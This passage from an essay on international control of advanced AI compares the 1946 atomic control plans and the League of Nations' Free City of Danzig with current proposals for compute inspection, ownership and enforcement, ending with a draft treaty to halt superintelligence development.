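The consultants wanted to spread the authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, rather than expect the authority to defend its plants against the countries where they stood. A government that seized the plants and stockpiles on its soil would gain no decisive lead, because its rivals could seize similar ones on theirs. Even if the plan collapsed, no country would be much worse off than the others.

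Under the plan, the United States would have released its knowledge in stages, with the design of the bomb last, and could have continued making bombs until a date that the plan left open. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just for the negotiations might save a capable country up to one year of a five-year bomb programme. The Soviet Union, however, would have had to accept controls while its rival was still armed. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, changed it in ways that made agreement harder, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who study the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the failure overdetermined because the two countries distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. The failure is therefore weak evidence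 against international ownership itself.

### Whether compute can play the part of uranium

Much of the 1946 argument applies to AI. The same chips can train a dangerous model, train a harmless one or answer customers' questions, so a state that promised to use its data centres peacefully would again be asking others to take its word. Advanced chips could also take the place of uranium as the scarce ingredient that makes control possible. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that their supply is more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

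The comparison weakens over time because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶ in a little over three years and 10²⁵ in less than seven. An authority that owned only the largest data centres would gradually lose control of that capability. Belfield accepts that algorithmic advances, or ways of training a model across many sites, would weaken the case for all his proposals.

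Owning the dangerous part of AI would also be far more disruptive. Zaidi and Dafoe note that in the 1940s governments funded and controlled nuclear technology, only a few places used it, and nobody knew its commercial value. Private companies lead in AI, and businesses all over the world already depend on it. The Atomic Development Authority would have taken over mines and government plants, whereas an AI authority that took over every large data centre would expropriate some of the world's most valuable companies.

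A large data centre has many innocent uses, so its existence alone is not evidence of a violation. To provide as clear a warning as the 1946 plan for atomic energy, the authority would have to own or license every cluster of advanced chips above a certain size, and perhaps rent out time on them. Any unlicensed cluster above that size would then be a breach, whatever it was computing.

Spreading data centres among members would offer less protection than spreading atomic plants. A state that seized an atomic plant would still need time to make bombs, but one that seized a data centre could use the models stored there almost at once. The other members would have machines of their own and perhaps copies of the models, but little time to react. A small lead might also matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can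 survive an attack and strike back, but that there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

### Five ways to divide ownership and inspection

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Belfield combines an inspection agency with a development project run by the United States and its allies. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, two members of a US-Chinese expert dialogue, made more modest recommendations, described in the Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an Open Global Investment model, in which investors from many countries would own shares in the companies that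 develop AGI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued the same year for government-licensed private bodies to check developers.

| Design | What the authority would hold | What inspectors would check | What would stay national or private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Uranium and thorium mines, plants for explosive material, research on explosives | Licensed activities, and signs of secret mines or plants | Medicine, most research, some power generation |
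| MAGIC | All development of advanced AI | Large training runs by anyone else | Narrow AI, built for particular tasks |
| Belfield | Nothing in the inspection agency; frontier training in a separate allied project | Chips, data centres and national regulation | Smaller models, and at first the companies' frontier models |
| Sisson and Jiang | Nothing | Nothing | All AI, with promises of human control over certain attacks |
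| Bostrom | Nothing; shareholders from many countries own the companies | Whatever the host government and any later agreements require | All development |
| Ball | Nothing | Safety and security at developers that opt in | All development |

MAGIC comes closest to the 1946 plan. Members would ban all other development of advanced AI, so any attempt would be a breach, whatever its purpose. But the proposal leaves aside whether states would accept the ban. MAGIC would still need thorough inspections, because a secret rival would have a strong incentive to catch up. If all its data centres were in one country, that country could seize the entire project.

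Belfield's plan is easier to start, because each part can build on national rules. Developers would first tell their own governments about large training runs, security measures, data centres and safety test results. An International AI Agency would then harmonise these rules, monitor whether states enforced them and promote benefit sharing. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified that state's rules. A registry would list each of these chips by an identity number, and auditors would randomly check who held them.

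The allied project would start as a pilot and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield sees better security as one of its advantages. In 2024, he found that no company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but only the two highest are meant to stop leading intelligence services. An authority that owned model weights would have to reach those levels, or its members' rivals could steal the weights.

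China would probably object to this arrangement, as it would to "Intelsat for AGI", because its rivals would own the leading project. It would also have to accept inspection to keep buying their chips. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's last phase. By then China might make enough advanced chips of its own, which would remove its main incentive to take part. The plan has also lost some of its basis in US policy, a 2023 executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

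Sisson's and Jiang's recommendations include no inspectors, despite the newspaper's comparison with nuclear safeguards. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems or on important infrastructure. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term for different practices.

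These promises would be very hard to inspect, because a software change could turn a human decision into an automatic one. The hotline might fail too. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who has questioned the existing US-Chinese crisis line because Chinese officials did not answer American calls when a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Even these proposals may be more than the two governments can agree on soon. Earlier in 2026, Brookings warned against treating their dialogue as an arms control negotiation and thought defining red lines was too ambitious for its next phase.

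Bostrom's model needs no new authority. He argues that it is more practical than a new international project, especially if AGI arrives soon, because companies, shares and contract law already exist. Foreign investors would gain a stake in the profits, and their governments would have less reason to obstruct the leading companies. "Intelsat for AGI" also proposes selling shares, but in a new project under government control.

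The model works only if the host government respects foreign shareholders' rights, so Bostrom wants stronger protection against expropriation. A government that believed AGI would decide a war could still take over the AI models, and shareholders abroad could do little more than sue. The model therefore suits countries that mainly fear missing out on the wealth from AI much better than those that fear military domination by the United States.

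Ball's scheme would be voluntary. Developers that met a private body's standards would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The government would audit these bodies and could withdraw their licences. Ball doubts that legislators and agencies can keep pace with the technology, and specialised private bodies could recruit experts and revise their standards faster. This partly answers the consultants' worry that inspectors would know less than the people they inspected. But the bodies would compete for developers' business, which could tempt them to be lenient. A foreign government would also have little reason to trust a certificate from a body that answered only to the US government, so private governance could support an agreement between rivals but not replace it.

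### What inspectors can count

The size of a training run is the easiest thing for inspectors to check. Suppose a developer wants to use 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield describes as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. A leading chip of 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. To finish in ninety days, the developer would need roughly 32,000 of these chips, which would draw about 45 megawatts, including cooling. A project of that size leaves traces in chip orders, electricity use and satellite images. A run one-hundredth the size would need about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, and could be hidden in an ordinary commercial building.

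Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to registered chips chosen at random, so that inspectors would not have to examine every one. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and inspectors would learn nothing else about its work. If a developer were secretly using 1 percent of its chips, 300 random challenges would have a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. The method fails for chips that are missing from the registry, so inspectors would also need to track chips from the factory onwards and find those that companies had bought before the registry began.

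Researchers are fairly optimistic about checking registered data centres. An Oxford study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, but others would need major investment in new equipment. The study suggests that a serious effort could make rules on AI in data centres verifiable within a few years. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks. It recommends protecting whistleblowers and using software and hardware to confirm developers' claims.

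### What inspectors cannot easily see

To learn more than how many chips are busy, inspectors have to look at the work itself, which could expose commercial and military secrets. The parties could instead agree in advance on a few narrow claims, such as that a run stayed below a compute limit, and let outsiders check only those. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends this approach, with model weights, training data and customer data kept out of inspectors' hands. Equipment could monitor power use and network traffic, and intelligence services, audits and whistleblowers would provide separate evidence. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by Dong published by Tsinghua University, likewise argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. However, a proof about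 one data centre cannot rule out activity in another.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study these methods together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more research, testing, and discussion with governments and industry. They also look for ways to develop the methods jointly, since neither country is likely to trust a device that the other designed alone.

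Algorithms are much harder to inspect than chips. A researcher can carry a better training method in her head, and many small experiments can lead to one without any crossing a compute threshold. Inspectors who don't know of the method will also misjudge how much a given number of chips can achieve, which is the problem the consultants foresaw with unfamiliar factories. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs, but research is harder to police. Ownership would solve only part of this problem, because an authority that employed leading researchers would know better what to look for, but those researchers could still take its methods home.

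Permanent inspectors inside the laboratories would see more than visiting ones. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees while a model is in training, so that they could test whether it had crossed agreed danger thresholds. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. But they have no such continuing role during development, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

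Such evaluators would nearly meet the consultants' standard that inspectors should know as much as operators, but they would also be in a good position to steal a laboratory's methods. The United States and China are each unlikely to give the other's evaluators that access. Evaluators from third countries might be easier to accept, but both governments would still have to trust them with secrets, and no treaty could undo a leak.

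## Enforcement without an armed force: the Free City of Danzig

When inspectors report a suspected breach, someone has to decide whether it broke the rules (adjudication) and, if it did, make the offender stop (enforcement). In Danzig, the League of Nations had a good system for deciding disputes but almost no means of enforcing its decisions. The system worked tolerably well for more than a decade, until a party that wanted to end it took over the city's government.

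### The design of 1920

After the First World War, Poland needed a seaport. Danzig lay at the mouth of Poland's main river, but more than nine in ten of its people were German. The Treaty of Versailles therefore gave the city to neither Poland nor Germany. Its people, about 370,000 of them, elected their own parliament, the Volkstag, and had their own government, the Senate. Poland had free use of the port, controlled most of the railways and conducted the city's foreign relations, and the city joined the Polish customs area. A Harbour Board of Danzigers and Poles ran the port under a neutral president.

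The League guaranteed the city's constitution. In an opinion on Danzig's criminal law, the Permanent Court of International Justice (1935), the world court of the time, recalled that under this guarantee the constitution and any change to it needed the League's approval. The city's public life also always had to conform to the constitution, and if Danzig misapplied it, the League had a right and a duty to intervene. The Senate had to answer the League's requests for information.

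The League's High Commissioner lived in the city and ruled on disputes between Danzig and Poland. Either side could appeal his rulings to the League Council, which could ask the Court for advice. He also warned the Council of threats to the constitution, but only the Council could decide whether the Senate had violated the constitution. He commanded no soldiers or police. If someone attacked the city or order broke down, the Council could ask Poland to send troops.

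### Ten letterboxes

The treaties let Poland run a postal service in the port of Danzig, but they did not say whether this meant a single office or a service for the public. Poland and Danzig first argued about a Polish sorting office at the main railway station. The High Commissioner ruled on the dispute in December 1922 and Poland appealed, but the two governments replaced his ruling with an agreement in April 1923, according to the League of Nations (1923).

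In January 1925, Poland put up ten letterboxes around the city and began to deliver mail. Danzig objected, and the High Commissioner took its side. Poland appealed, and the Council turned to the Permanent Court of International Justice. In *Polish Postal Service in Danzig* (1925), the judges considered whether to read Poland's rights narrowly because they limited Danzig's self-government, but thought the treaty clear enough without such a rule. In May, they advised that Poland could collect and deliver mail for anyone within the port. Nobody had defined where the port ended, so the Council had experts draw a line, which it adopted in September. The dispute took about eight months, and both sides accepted the result.

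Danzig could accept losing this case. It depended on Polish trade, and it needed the League's protection against Poland more than it needed a monopoly on letterboxes. Poland needed the port and could expect to lose other cases. The prospect of a ruling also encouraged both sides to settle. In 1923, they resolved about thirty questions in two weeks, as the League of Nations recorded that autumn.

The system was often slow. Poland submitted one customs complaint in September 1931 and did not get a final decision until February 1933. Ross describes the frustration of people in the international zones, who could wait years for answers to basic questions about their status. The League had a faster emergency procedure against "direct action", where one side changed the situation without waiting for a ruling. When Poland announced in 1932 that the city's railways would have to take Polish currency,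 this procedure led to an agreement within about three weeks of the dispute reaching the Council.

Even in these years, a state could get by force what it had failed to get by legal argument. In *Polish War Vessels in the Port of Danzig* (1931), the Court advised that the treaties gave Poland no right to keep warships in the harbour. Six months later, Poland sent a destroyer into the harbour without permission while British ships were visiting. In August 1932, Danzig signed an agreement giving the Polish navy facilities there. The High Commissioner presided over this settlement, but he could not have made Poland respect the Court's opinion.

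The League did better in March 1933. Danzig had just ended a special arrangement for policing the harbour, and Poland landed about 120 soldiers to reinforce the guard at the Westerplatte, its munitions depot at the harbour mouth. The titles listed in the Free City Sourcebook show that the Council treated both moves as direct action. Within about ten days, Poland agreed to withdraw the soldiers and Danzig agreed to restore the old policing. Each side could undo its own move in exchange for the other's, and neither wanted to destroy the arrangement.

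### How the Nazi party took over

The Nazi party won the Volkstag election of May 1933 with just over 50 percent of the valid votes and 38 of the 72 seats. Two weeks earlier, the party had promised the High Commissioner, Helmer Rosting, that it would observe the constitution and respect Poland's rights. Rosting describes the campaign in a report printed in the League of Nations' *Free City of Danzig* (1934).

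The party had already shown that it would use the courts against its opponents. On 12 May, a Nazi union official obtained a provisional court order and had a bailiff take over the offices of the Socialist trade unions. Rosting asked the local party leader to remove the Nazi flag from the building. The leader replied that the flag had been hoisted by a private person who legally held the premises, but he took it down as a courtesy to Rosting. Ten days later, the court confirmed its order.

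In June 1933, the Volkstag passed an enabling law that let the Senate legislate by decree "within the frame of the Constitution". Earlier governments had used similar laws. Two years later, the Senate decreed that courts could punish acts that no law prohibited if "sound popular feeling" demanded punishment and the basic idea of some existing law applied. The opposition parties petitioned the new High Commissioner, the Irish diplomat Sean Lester, who forwarded their complaint to the Council. The Court found the decrees unconstitutional in December 1935, only three months after the petition.

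By then, the Senate had announced that it would not carry out some of the Council's earlier recommendations, although its president, Arthur Greiser, had promised in May 1935 to follow the Council's interpretation of the constitution. In January 1936, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, who handled Danzig for the Council, openly doubted the Senate's good faith. The League of Nations (1936) minutes show that representatives of seven other governments supported him, but none of them named a penalty. The Senate nevertheless agreed to revise the laws, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Danzig Accedes to Council's Orders to Revise Unconstitutional Laws*.

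Greiser worked with Lester for a few months, and on 3 June wrote to congratulate him on the extension of his term. A month later, Greiser told the Council in Geneva that it should either stop the High Commissioner from dealing with the constitution or abolish the post. By then Germany had reoccupied the Rhineland unopposed, and the League was about to abandon its sanctions against Italy.

Lester described what followed in a report of September 1936, which the League of Nations printed in its *Official Journal*. The Senate had stopped answering his letters. Police stood at the door of his office, and a new decree against passing on information made it dangerous to bring him a petition. The government had closed every opposition newspaper for five months to a year. The Waikato Times' *Nazi Senate* (1936) repeats a Paris newspaper's claim that a clerk refused to send Lester's telegram to Geneva,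 so he had to drive to Poland to send it. Lester's report does not mention this.

### The Council retreats

In October 1936, the Council asked Poland to find a way to end the Senate's obstruction. Poland obtained a one-sentence declaration from the Senate that it based its relations with the High Commissioner on "the legal Statute in force". In return, Poland advised that the High Commissioner should avoid hampering the city's internal administration and give special weight to information from the Senate. The text is in the League of Nations' *Free City of Danzig* (1937).

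The Council accepted this in January 1937. It praised Lester highly but transferred his successor's power to put constitutional questions on its agenda to a committee of three foreign ministers. Lester had suggested the change himself, to make his successor's position easier. Eden conceded that the League's work on the constitution depended largely on the Senate's cooperation (League of Nations minutes, 1937). In the House of Commons, Josiah Wedgwood asked whether the settlement was a "definite surrender" of the city's workers and minorities, and Eden asked for time to see how it worked (Hansard, 1 February 1937).

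The Treaty of Versailles expressly placed Danzig's constitution under the League's guarantee. The Spectator's *The Problem of Danzig* defended the settlement by arguing that the League's only purpose in the city was to arbitrate between Germans and Poles, a reading that was convenient in 1937 but is hard to reconcile with the treaty.

The next High Commissioner, the Swiss historian Carl Burckhardt, relied on negotiation with the Nazi leaders and sometimes won delays. By the end of 1937, the party had dissolved or absorbed all the other German parties. The city's Jews had only a promise from the Senate to protect them. After talks with Lester, the Senate had declared that it did not intend to discriminate against any part of the population, according to JTA's *Lester Reports Attempt to Aid Jews of Danzig*. In November 1938, the Senate introduced Nazi racial laws. Burckhardt reported them as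 a breach of the constitution, but he was said to oppose an inquiry by jurists because it would take too long, according to another JTA report. Most of Danzig's Jews had left by the following summer.

On 1 September 1939, a German warship that had come on a supposed courtesy visit opened fire on the Westerplatte. Albert Forster, the city's Nazi party leader, proclaimed Danzig's union with Germany and ordered Burckhardt to leave. Danzig police and SS men attacked the Polish post office, where the staff held out for most of the day.

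### What the League lacked

The High Commissioner had no force of his own, so he could not keep the police away from his visitors. A few hundred international police might have protected petitioners, newspapers and public meetings. The League sent international troops to the Saar for the vote there, but Germany had consented. In May 1933, a British member of parliament asked the government to propose a mixed League force for Danzig instead of a Polish one, and the foreign secretary declined to answer (Hansard, 15 May 1933). Polish troops would have been the worst choice, because most inhabitants would have seen them as the start of an annexation.

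The League also had no member willing to use force on its behalf. Poland had the nearest army, but it had signed a non-aggression declaration with Germany in January 1934 and now settled its quarrels with Danzig directly. At the end of 1935, seventeen disputes that the two sides had earlier sent to the High Commissioner were on hold. Greiser told a Polish newspaper in August 1936 that Danzig would issue no decrees restricting Polish rights, and that he objected only to the High Commissioner's interference in internal affairs. In effect, he was offering Poland everything it wanted from the guarantee if it did not defend the rest. The opposition and the Jews, who depended on the rest, had no seat on the Council. Poland therefore kept its rights longer than they did, until Germany turned against it in 1939.

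Soldiers would not have been enough, because the League also had no way to act against a government that broke the rules while appearing to follow them. If the Council objected to a decree, the Senate could withdraw it and issue another. The Council could not suspend the Senate, dismiss an official or order a new election. Much of the pressure came from courts, bailiffs and party members, and the Senate could deny responsibility for them. The League dealt with Greiser as head of the government, but Greiser took his orders from Forster through the party. In notes of December 1935, now in the UN Archives Geneva, Lester treated Forster as the city's real dictator. JTA's *Lester Urges League to Probe Danzig* reported that he also recommended a commission of inquiry and "other means" if the Senate persisted. But the League had no other obvious powers to use.

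### Whether any design could have survived German rearmament

A sceptic can reply that these gaps hardly mattered, because Germany was rearming and meant to take the city. Lester's evidence gives this some support. The Senate's policy changed suddenly in mid-June 1936, for no reason he could find in Danzig, which suggests that the decision came from Berlin. By 1939, only an army able to defeat Germany could have kept Danzig free. Britain and France went to war after Germany invaded Poland, but they did not save the city.

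Rearmament explains the annexation much better than it explains the loss of the constitution, which was well under way by 1935. In 1933, Germany's army was still much smaller than Poland's. The Nazi party also had less control over Danzig than over Germany. In the election of April 1935, it sought the two-thirds majority needed to propose changes to the constitution but won only 57 to 58 percent of the vote, despite controlling the police and much of the press. The Senate also backed down in January 1936 after only a stern debate in Geneva.

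A High Commissioner with his own police and the power to annul decrees might therefore have preserved an opposition for several more years. But he would have been governing against the wishes of a majority, with a hostile Germany next door, and the League might have backed down sooner. Even with these powers, he probably could not have saved the Free City.

### A host that wants to leave

Adjudication can settle disputes between parties who want to stay in an arrangement, but it cannot restrain one who wants to end it. A government that loses a case will usually obey if obeying would harm it less than the collapse of the arrangement and any penalty for defiance combined. In 1925, the Danzig Senate stood to lose a postal monopoly by obeying and the League's protection by refusing. The later Nazi Senate wanted the arrangement to end and faced no penalty, so faster rulings or better judges would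 not have given it a reason to obey.

An AI project would face the same problem if its rulings depended on the goodwill of the state that held the hardware. Suppose the United States hosted the data centres of "Intelsat for AGI" and the members refused to let it deploy a model. The United States might obey while it still wanted the members' money and chip-making equipment, but the ruling would not stop it if it decided it could do better alone. It would also be a much more formidable opponent than Danzig, a weak city with a strong patron, and no member could send troops to seize an American data centre.

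The host could also follow legal procedures. It could use an emergency law to reserve computing power for national defence, deny security clearances to foreign staff, or classify the records of what the machines were doing. Each step might be legal under the host's own law and arguable under the treaty. The Court gave its opinion on Danzig's criminal decrees in just over two months, which is fast for a court. But a host with the model weights could copy them in hours and use them throughout the case.

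Smooth cooperation on everyday business would not reliably predict how the host would behave in such a conflict. In the year to October 1936, ship arrivals in Danzig rose from 4,538 to 5,198 and the Harbour Board was building a new grain silo, even as the constitutional guarantee was failing. An AI project could likewise share computing time and profits fairly for years without its host ever having to obey a ruling it thought vital to resist.

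The other members would have one advantage that the League lacked, because they could block imports of many of the replacement chips and parts that data centres need. But a supply ban works slowly, since existing machines can run for years. A technical lock that stopped the machines unless the members regularly renewed their permission could work faster. It would also stop them if the members could not agree, whereas in Danzig every delay in the Council helped the Senate. The lock would have to withstand engineers with physical access to the hardware and government backing, and nobody has shown that one can.

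The members would also need information that did not pass through the host. Three years before the annexation, the Danzig Senate stopped answering questions and frightened off petitioners. The Council responded by advising the next High Commissioner to take account of a report that favoured using information from the Senate itself. An AI treaty could treat a blocked inspection or a missing log as a breach in itself, so that the members could act without first proving what the host was hiding.

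## Punishing violations: the Baruch Plan's veto dispute and a draft agreement on superintelligence

In Danzig, the League of Nations could find that a government had broken the rules but had no penalty to impose. The United States tried to settle penalties in advance when it proposed an atomic authority to the United Nations in June 1946. Its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, wanted punishment to be certain even for a great power.

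### What Baruch added

Baruch kept the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's central proposal, an authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. His speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), added penalties for five offences: illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating material for one, seizing the authority's property, deliberately obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He left the choice of penalties to the negotiators but suggested putting individuals on trial, as the Allies were then doing with Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. Zaidi and Dafoe list atomic attack among the possible punishments, although the speech never mentions it.

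The Soviet Union could have used its veto in the Security Council to block any penalty against itself. Baruch insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He did not propose changing the veto in any other field.

His main argument was about speed. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an atomic plant on its soil might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. A long debate in the Security Council could use up much of that time.

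The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the controls were working and the penalties were in place.

### Ban first or control first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, described Gromyko's proposal in a telegram as a ban on making and using atomic weapons, along with the destruction of existing stocks. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States would have had three months after the treaty took effect to destroy its bombs. Two committees under the Security Council would have organised the exchange of atomic information and checked that states kept the agreement, and the veto would have remained. Violations would have counted as crimes against humanity, but each state would have set the penalties in its own law.

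| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | States create the authority, which surveys the world's uranium and thorium | The United States destroys its bombs |
| Later steps | The authority takes over dangerous plants in stages, and the United States gives up its bombs last | States exchange information, and a committee checks compliance |
| Side at greater risk | The Soviet Union, until the last stage | The United States, from the first months |

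Zaidi and Dafoe say that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. Baruch's speech refers to world supplies, but General Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output, so they would have learned mostly about Soviet deposits from a survey.

The US Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, objected to this in 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got, or how much uranium and thorium it had. Under the plan, it would have had to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the early stages having given up very little.

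Inspection would also have shown the Americans where to bomb. Some American generals and commentators favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons. Soviet officials did not expect the authority to be neutral either. One of their scientific advisers, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, predicted that it would probably be American in practice.

The United States had its own reasons to reject the order of steps Gromyko proposed. It had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. If it had destroyed its bombs first, its only protection would have been a Soviet promise not to build any, a committee subject to the Soviet veto, and penalties under Soviet law.

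A state's promise to disarm later is believable only if the state will still want to disarm when the time comes. By the last stage of Baruch's plan, the United States would have learned the Soviet secrets and still had its own bombs, so it would have had less to gain from completing the plan than it had at the start. Gromyko's proposal to disarm first had the same weakness, since the Soviet Union could have refused inspectors once the American bombs were gone.

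Negotiators can sometimes solve this problem by dividing a deal into small matching steps, so that neither side gains much by stopping after any one of them. This works best when a state can reverse its concessions if the other side cheats. The United States could have destroyed its bombs a few at a time and built new ones if the deal collapsed. But neither country could have taken back information it had shared, such as the locations of Soviet mines or American knowledge of how to build a bomb.

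American officials also disagreed about how strict the sequence should be. The State Department's plan of December 1945 let the process move to a new stage before the previous one was complete. When Secretary of State James Byrnes presented the American proposal in Moscow that month, he left out key passages on stages. This upset Truman, and Byrnes later had to put them back.

### The vote, and how sincere the two sides were

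Neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At the end of December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Council had only eleven members, and the ten votes and two abstentions fit the commission. Soviet support was indispensable, so the abstention ended any real chance of agreement. The talks continued without progress until August 1949, when the first Soviet atomic test ended the American monopoly that the talks had been about.

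Both governments probably expected the talks to fail. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the US administration had lost hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. Historians largely conclude that Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one, because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. General Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed about four.

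Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb from August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

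Some Americans were sincere, including the consultants who wrote the original plan. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a coalition for international control can include such people alongside officials who only want to look cooperative, and that these officials drop their support quickly when talks stall. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Neither government seriously looked for an order of steps that would work, so the episode cannot show that none existed. But each side's objections to the other's order were sound, and sincere negotiators would have had to answer them too.

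### Whether removing the veto could have mattered

Many delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause missed the point, because if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse and a veto there would hardly matter. Wallace added that the other signatories could then, without a vote, do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war.

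This argument is convincing for a serious breach by the Soviet Union, but removing the veto could still have mattered in smaller cases. The UN could have punished a weaker country that had a great power's protection, or imposed penalties short of war. Removing the veto would also have given an American-led majority legal authority to act against the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had good reason to expect such a majority, since ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. Under the clause, the Soviet Union would have given up legal protection it valued, and the United States would have gained little practical power in return.

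The United States could not realistically have carried out the punishment anyway. It had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where many of the targets were. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after demobilising. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that even a limited strike would probably have led to a general war, in which Soviet troops would have occupied much of Europe for at least a year.

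The Soviet atomic test of 1949 broke no treaty, since none existed, but it created the danger that Baruch's penalties were meant to prevent. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb. It might have been more willing to go to war if the Soviet Union had broken a treaty, but the war would probably have been just as destructive. Even if Baruch had removed the veto from the Charter, the threat of punishment might not have been believable.

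### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Wallace assumed that each state would decide for itself how to respond to a serious breach. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this a right under the treaty they draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and propose a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely.

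The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council. The Council would set policy by consensus and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would run the monitoring. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits on computing or research immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

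The main limits apply to the compute used for training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
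| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are so strict that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have been illegal. The limit in MacAskill's plan is a thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. People could keep using existing models.

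Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which were leading AI chips in 2023, would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored group of this size could do small training runs, but a banned run would take years. Companies could keep their chips, although some would have to move them to larger data centres and use them remotely.

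The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much more efficient to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen chips could train it in a week. To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments might track many of them.

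### Who finds a breach and who acts

A government that suspected a violation would first raise its concern with the suspected country, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the government could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection of the suspected site. Once the Council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

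The Council would also decide whether a member had broken the agreement. The draft treats any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the Council would not have to prove the developer's intent. It could then impose more monitoring, require the offender to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

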